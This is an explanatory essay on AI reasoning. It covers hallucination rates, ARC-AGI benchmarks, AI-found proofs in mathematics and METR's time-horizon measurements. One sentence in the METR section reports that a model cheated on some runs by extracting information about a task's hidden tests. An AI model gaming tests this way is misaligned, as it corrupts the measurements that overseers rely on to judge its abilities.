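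Those AIME figures overstate the method's benefit because they compare it with a model that had no reinforcement learning. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, from the same starting point and on the same problems, scored 58% and used even fewer tokens than Shim and colleagues' model. Their model used its thinking mode on every AIME problem, so being able to switch modes made no difference there. On an easier set of altered school problems, the two models were about equally accurate, but Shim and colleagues' model used 1,052 tokens per problem, compared with 1,358 for the other. The method needs problems with checkable answers to estimate difficulty and assign rewards.

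### Knowing when to decline

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful first answer is to give no answer. The firm Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), and those for the other three models below are in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026).

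| Model | Effort | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Astra's rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were false. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gives six wrong answers and declines four. Its rate is 6/10, or 60%. Another gets 30 right, gives seven wrong answers and declines 63, for a rate of 7/70, or 10%. The first model's rate is six times as high, although it gives fewer wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

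Even a perfectly calibrated model would not score zero if it answered whenever its confidence was fairly high. If it answers 80 questions with 90% confidence and declines 20, it will get about eight wrong, and its rate will be 8/28, or 29%. The measure therefore depends on both the model's calibration and how confident it must be before it answers. A gap as wide as the one between 4% and 59% still matters to users, because it affects how much they should trust a confident answer to an obscure question.

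Training can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right is worth more than declining. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), so answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4, when it is more than 80% sure. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, so it should be much higher when a nurse asks about a dose than in a pub quiz.

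### Who controls the effort

A user can set a general level of thinking effort but doesn't mark which questions need more thought. With adaptive thinking (described in *How LLM reasoning works*), the model decides whether to think for each request, and at lower effort it may skip thinking on easy ones.

Training largely determines how a model's effort varies between questions. Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at three effort levels and found that the match with human response times hardly changed. The setting barely affected how much the models wrote about arithmetic, and the order of tasks from least to most effort stayed the same. They conclude that the setting limits the effort a model can use, while the model learned in training how to divide it. Other models respond much more strongly to the setting, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Humanity's First Exam.

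Raising a model's reasoning effort also doesn't always make its judgement more independent. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store. With high reasoning effort, a preselected product influenced the models less on average, but a cue about other people's choices influenced them more.

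Within the limits a user sets, a trained model can give more thought to one question than to another without anyone telling it to. But it has to decide whether to think before it has done any thinking, so it relies on a fast judgement of how hard the question looks. People may do something similar when a vague feeling of doubt makes them look again. This fast judgement works well when hard questions look hard. The car-wash question looks easy, so a model that skips thinking on easy-looking questions is likely to skip it there.

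## Solving unfamiliar problems

Rejecting a bad first answer helps only if the model can find a better one. On a familiar type of problem, it can often apply a method it has practised, but when a problem is unlike anything in its training, it first has to work out the rules. Researchers test this ability with puzzles and games designed to be new to the model. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a harder test, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve some famous ones.

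### Why skill alone proves little

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had mostly measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess or image recognition. Chollet objected that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A program may play superb chess mainly because it has practised on millions of games, and still have no way to learn draughts.

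Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of the definition written as a dialogue, quotes his distinction between intelligence, "which is a process", and skill, which is the output of that process. Without most of the formal detail, his measure for a given level of skill is

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

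averaged over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is greater when the test differs more from anything the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50,000. By this measure, the program that needed only 50 rounds is more intelligent.

A language model is hard to score this way because its experience includes much of what people have written. Test designers can get around this by choosing tasks on which that experience is little help. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition also supports choosing such tasks. If intuition is recognition, it should fail when the rule is new, because there is nothing to recognise.

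### An ARC puzzle step by step

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and its output, followed by one more input. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then produce the missing output exactly. The rules draw only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

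Suppose every input in a puzzle has some grey shapes and one coloured dot, and in every output one of the shapes has changed colour.

| Pair | Input | Output | Rules it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes of 3, 4 and 6 cells, with a red dot beside the 6-cell shape | The 6-cell shape is red | Paint the smallest shape |
| 2 | Shapes of 2, 5 and 7 cells, with a blue dot beside the 2-cell shape | The 7-cell shape is blue | Paint the nearest shape; always use red |
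| 3 | A tall shape of 5 cells and a squat one of 9, with a green dot | The squat shape is green | Paint the tallest shape |

After the first pair, a solver might think that the dot colours whatever is next to it, but the second pair doesn't fit this rule. The rule that the dot colours the tallest shape might fit the first two pairs but not the third. This leaves the rule that the shape with the most cells takes the dot's colour. The solver then applies this rule to the final input, which might have five shapes and a yellow dot.

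Someone who trusts the first rule that comes to mind will often get such a puzzle wrong. A good solver treats that rule as a hypothesis and checks it against every pair, which is much like what psychologists call System 2 thinking. Guessing is very unlikely to work, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

### From grids to games without instructions

The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Language models that answered immediately did badly on them, but an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored above 75% in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. In the puzzle above, for example, the dot might colour the largest shape if it is in a corner and the smallest shape otherwise. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the new version was a response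 to systems that had beaten the old one by using more computing power.

"ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that o3 scored 3% on the new puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests and an annual contest.

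Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, yet they improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one strong entry that works rather like the solver above. Several copies of an open model each write small programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, then run them on the examples. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours.

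Much simpler systems also solve some of the puzzles. A network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of a public set with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. These results partly support that concern, because the type of puzzle is no longer unfamiliar after years of published examples, even though each puzzle has a new rule.

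ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player has to learn how the game works by acting, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the six preview games. Each had eight to ten levels, and every new level added something the player hadn't met.

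*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores players on action efficiency, meaning how few moves they need in a game they have never seen. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the test favours deliberation over trial and error. A player who studies the screen for an hour and then finishes in ten moves scores higher than one who tries a hundred moves in a minute. When the test came out, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

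### What changed when models kept their reasoning

In September, six months after that launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it with different software.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
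| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The November figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from Mowshowitz's "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026), and the December figures are from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's Portuguese-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

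ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of both settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

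The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the software around the model, which seems only partly right. The adapted software holds no information about any game, so the model still has to discover the rules and the goal. People also remember their earlier thoughts between moves, whereas a model in the standard setup is like someone with amnesia who relies on written notes. The adapted setup therefore seems fairer for a comparison with people.

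The standard setup tests whether a model can tell what it will need to remember, which also matters. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% supports the claim that a model with software that preserves its reasoning can learn these games as efficiently as people. Its score of 70.3% in the standard setup is better evidence of how well it manages its own memory.

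ARC Prize also varied GPT-6 Astra's thinking effort. The table gives the score and the cost of a complete run, to the nearest $100, at four of the six settings.

| Thinking effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
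| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Thinking effort hardly affected the score in the adapted setup. Even with effort set to none, the model could probably do much of its working in the text it wrote between moves, so the score doesn't show that it solved the games by intuition. Lower effort raised the cost in this setup, presumably because the model made more moves and each move required another request.

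People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed. The cheapest run in the table cost about as much as 1,350 such attempts.

The model compares better with people on the number of moves. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as its baseline. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is harder to beat because it leaves out players who gave up, but the people had no scratch pad. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need much more exploration than people, and it now acknowledges that this was wrong.

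The model's notes look like working theories of the games. It tracked objects and coordinates in its own compact notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could also run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, a check that a player who only recognised familiar situations would not need.

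Some at OpenAI presented these results as the arrival of AGI, but ARC Prize did not, in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It calls Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He felt vindicated by the notation but called its robustness the key open question. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas.

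### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

Open problems in mathematics are more unfamiliar than games, because no one knows the answer or even whether current methods are enough to find it. A game's designer already knows how to win, and someone has usually written about similar games.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. Engineers and scientists use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit within a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how such a "blowup" can happen. If a speed v starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, then

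dv/dt = v², which gives v = 1 / (1 − t).

The speed is 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and it becomes infinite at time 1. In a real fluid, viscosity (internal friction) works against this by evening out differences in speed. The total energy must also stay finite, but this doesn't rule out a blowup. For example, suppose each swirl in a series is half as wide as the one before and twice as fast. It then has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it has half the energy of the one before. The speeds grow without limit, but the total energy is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

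On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a blowup, in which a fluid's speed becomes infinite, can occur. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner while it spins ever faster. The force has to be smooth because getting infinite speed from an infinite push would prove nothing. The hard part was therefore to make several terms in the equations grow without limit while cancelling so exactly that only a smooth force remains. The official problem allows such a force. Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) discusses later AI-assisted work that uses no outside force.

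The agents found the argument, but OpenAI's staff managed the project. The staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.

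A group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. People decided where to direct the system, a judgement that has no automatic check, and the system did the mathematics.

### A shortcut that nobody expected

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. For example, an organiser might have n yes-or-no decisions to make and a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or hire a band". A condition is met if at least one of its parts is true. The problem is to determine whether some set of decisions meets every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than a billion billion for 60 decisions.

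Cleverer methods were already faster than this, but their running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth was unavoidable and that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs about 2^(cn) steps. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra decisions would at least double the work.

OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that the new method's running time is governed by 2 raised to a power that grows like

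n × (log log n / √log n).

The fraction in brackets shrinks towards zero very slowly as n grows, but it eventually falls below any fixed c. The table uses base-2 logarithms and ignores a constant factor in the exponent.

| Number of decisions, n | Value of the fraction |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (decisions and conditions). Even a list of 2²⁵⁶ decisions would have about 10⁷⁷ entries, not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the method has no practical use on any real computer. Its importance is theoretical, because researchers had assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. Those conclusions may still be true,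 but they have lost that support. Fortnow notes that the method also gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

Anthropic published its own refutation a day after OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens and found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Someone had presumably given the model the problem, but people did much less here than in OpenAI's work on fluids. Both companies' refutations have Lean proofs. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper lists the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs for human readers.

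### Recombination, scale and borrowed ideas

A Lean check fully answers the objection that a model's plausible argument may contain a hidden gap. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound. But Lean would accept the same proof whether its author found it through insight, by copying a colleague or by trying things at random, so objections about how a model found its proof need other evidence.

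One such objection is that the companies have replaced insight with an enormous search. The Navier–Stokes effort was certainly enormous. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 working years for one person. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion across all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million.

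Even so, blind search can't explain the result. If a proof required just 100 choices with ten options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and 130 billion tokens would cover almost none of them. The agents must have been good at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, much as AlphaGo Zero's network guided its search towards promising moves. The 3-SAT result is stronger evidence against the objection, because Claude used about one nine-thousandth as many tokens. That figure may leave out failed attempts, but such a small number makes it hard to argue that success depends on thousands of agents.

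Companies also publish mainly their successes. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. OpenAI must therefore have tried more than 3,700. A mathematician would be proud to solve even one of them, but with such a low success rate, nobody can yet count on a model to solve a particular open problem.

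The objection that people supplied the main idea is much stronger for Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built blowups from an infinite cascade of layers, each well behaved by itself. But adding up the layers could make the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to find a cascade that kept the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

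OpenAI's staff also began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even a rumour helps researchers, because it suggests that a solution is within reach. This one turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using AI to extend the same approach. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the pair had done with its models. OpenAI denies seeing any of that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped to improve its models.

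Because of all this, OpenAI's agents deserve less credit for originality. The credit due for their reasoning falls by less, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed the last step themselves. No similar human precursor is known for the 3-SAT algorithm, although the model had learned from a large literature. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works on subjects as far apart as satisfiability and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

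That range of references could also support the most common objection, that models only recombine methods people already have. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI partly agreed. Commenting on an earlier result that refuted a conjecture, he said that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new" but had executed like an amazing mathematician. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Scientific American that some problems only have a reputation for being hard, so experts avoid them and miss an easy solution. Something similar may have happened with 3-SAT, since researchers who believed the hypothesis had little reason to look for a faster method.

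In a weak sense, the recombination objection applies to all mathematics, because every formal proof combines accepted axioms and rules. It is interesting only if it means, as Steven Byrnes argued, that models can't form the new concepts some problems require. A checked proof can't settle this, because Lean accepts both a definition that opens up a field and one that merely shortens a formula. Better evidence would be mathematicians using a concept from an AI proof on problems the model never saw. That takes longer than the few weeks that had passed since these proofs appeared.

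Forecasts about the limits of recombination have a poor record so far. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. He has given up predicting what they will prove next, except that he still believes P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

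## Long projects and work without a checkable answer

Lean can check a proof, and the rules of a game settle whether a player has won. Most professional work takes longer, and often nobody can tell quickly whether the result is good. These two difficulties don't always occur together. A programmer may spend a week fixing a bug and then confirm the fix with a single test, while an editor may judge an opening paragraph in ten seconds and never find out whether the judgement was right. The research group METR has the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete, and in 2026 it also tested the models' judgement.

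### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time or at another stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours.
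2. The model attempts each task six times, in a harness that lets it use software tools, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success at different human times.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

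The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each time the task doubles in length, the right side falls by β, so a large β means the model's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. METR fits α and β separately for each model.

Here is an invented example. A model tries ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, which makes 60 attempts per length.

| Human time | Successes in 60 attempts | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
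|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 | 83% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 37 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 32 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 17 | 28% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 14 | 23% | 20% |

With t in minutes, the best fit is α ≈ 4.79 and β ≈ 0.69. At this slope, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. They are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes (the 80% horizon), 2 to 1 at one hour, and even at two hours (the 50% horizon).

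The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. As METR (2026) pointed out in January, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Suppose the invented model improves to 26 successes on the eight-hour tasks and does as well as before on the others. The new curve is flatter. Its 50% horizon rises to about 2 hours 35 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to about 21.

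A model with a two-hour horizon can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

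Other curves also fit this sort of data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with one in which success falls by a constant factor for every extra minute a task takes a human, which is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. With a 50% horizon of two hours, that curve gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 6% chance of success at eight hours, where the logistic curve in the example gives 30 minutes and 20%. On the Project Euler problems, which combine mathematics and programming, the two curves gave much the same ranking of models. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of success on one benchmark, not as evidence of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

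### From minutes to a working week

METR published its first series in March 2025. The table covers the series from GPT-4 onwards, mostly using figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version with 228 tasks. The last row is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
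| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Horizons doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

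Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 got halfway there within weeks. At least some of the time, it solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, leaving few tasks hard enough to measure it. Cotra raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

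METR needed longer tasks and added them in its update of 20 November. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and that others are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

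The old and new figures agree fairly well. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by about six in that time, from 5.3 hours to 32, compared with roughly 40 hours in a working week. At this rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, faster than Ngo's rough 2023 estimate of tenfold every year and a half.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the horizons

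A time horizon can be no more accurate than the human completion times it is based on, and for long tasks these are often estimates. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the human times across the whole suite come from an expert's estimate or a similar substitute.

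*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post from 29 November, tests how much METR's results depend on its treatment of human completion times. METR's calculation treats each time as exact and ignores failed attempts, so a task that three people finished in two hours and two people never finished counts as a two-hour task. Accounting for the failures increases the estimated task lengths and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

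An error that affects all tasks equally would have this effect. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finished them faster than a typical expert would. Suppose horizons rose from one hour to 16 on METR's figures, which is four doublings, but a typical expert needs 32 hours for the tasks METR counts as 16. The true rise is then five doublings in the same period, so the doubling time is a fifth shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

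METR thinks another error has the opposite effect. The people it hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so they probably take longer than someone who does the same work every day. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

Horizons also depend on choices unrelated to human times. When METR changed its suite of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less (METR (2026)). In June it found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, such as by extracting information about a task's hidden tests (METR (2026)).

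*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to METR's time-horizon data. The curves match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts, so even if the trend is sturdy, a forecaster can't tell from the horizons up to early 2026 whether growth is speeding up.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian questioned a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, and allowed the increase in difficulty to differ from one doubling to the next.

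Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily overall with the time a task takes people, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do a typical 3-minute task can therefore do many 25-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had held back, their estimates predicted success better than METR's on all 12 measures. The improvement was clearest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

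They don't explain the flat stretch. A 25-minute task may often take a person longer than a 3-minute one because there is more to read and type, which adds little difficulty for a model. That would fit the earlier evidence that human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model directly from which tasks it solved, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's original estimates. METR's chart therefore still appears to be a good record of growing ability on this suite, but its labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy. The new and longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and METR's standard curve would not show either.

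### Why a software horizon is not a t-AGI rating

METR's suite covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while Ngo's t-AGI covers most cognitive tasks, so a 40-hour horizon on the suite does not establish t-AGI with t set to a week. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon is 40 hours, a field two orders of magnitude behind has a horizon of 24 minutes.

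In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found this, one on understanding videos and the other on a wide range of paid work. If models fail about as often on five-minute tasks as on five-hour ones, the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success has little meaning.

The two measures also define success differently. Ngo's compares a machine's work with that of experts, while METR's only requires the work to pass a fixed test, so a program that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one. The 50% rate is a fairer comparison with people than it seems. If finishing times are spread evenly around their geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, a person given exactly the mean time would finish about half the tasks they are able to do.

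METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Each one is self-contained and has clear instructions, whereas people at work rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project's history. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

Cotra raises a different problem, which is that there may be few year-long tasks that can't be divided. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to share out, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people normally split a project that takes several years of work among a team. If few long projects have to be done as a single task, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out.

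Cotra doubts that dividing up a long project will fully work, because someone has to find a good way to divide it. Splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. That planning is hard to score, because a bad division may cause no visible trouble until the parts fail to fit together.

### METR's tests of judgement

Automating AI research requires this sort of judgement. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model for ten working days on five tasks to help assess whether it would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, where the result can be checked with a clock and a test. Another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality,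 which can't be checked that way.

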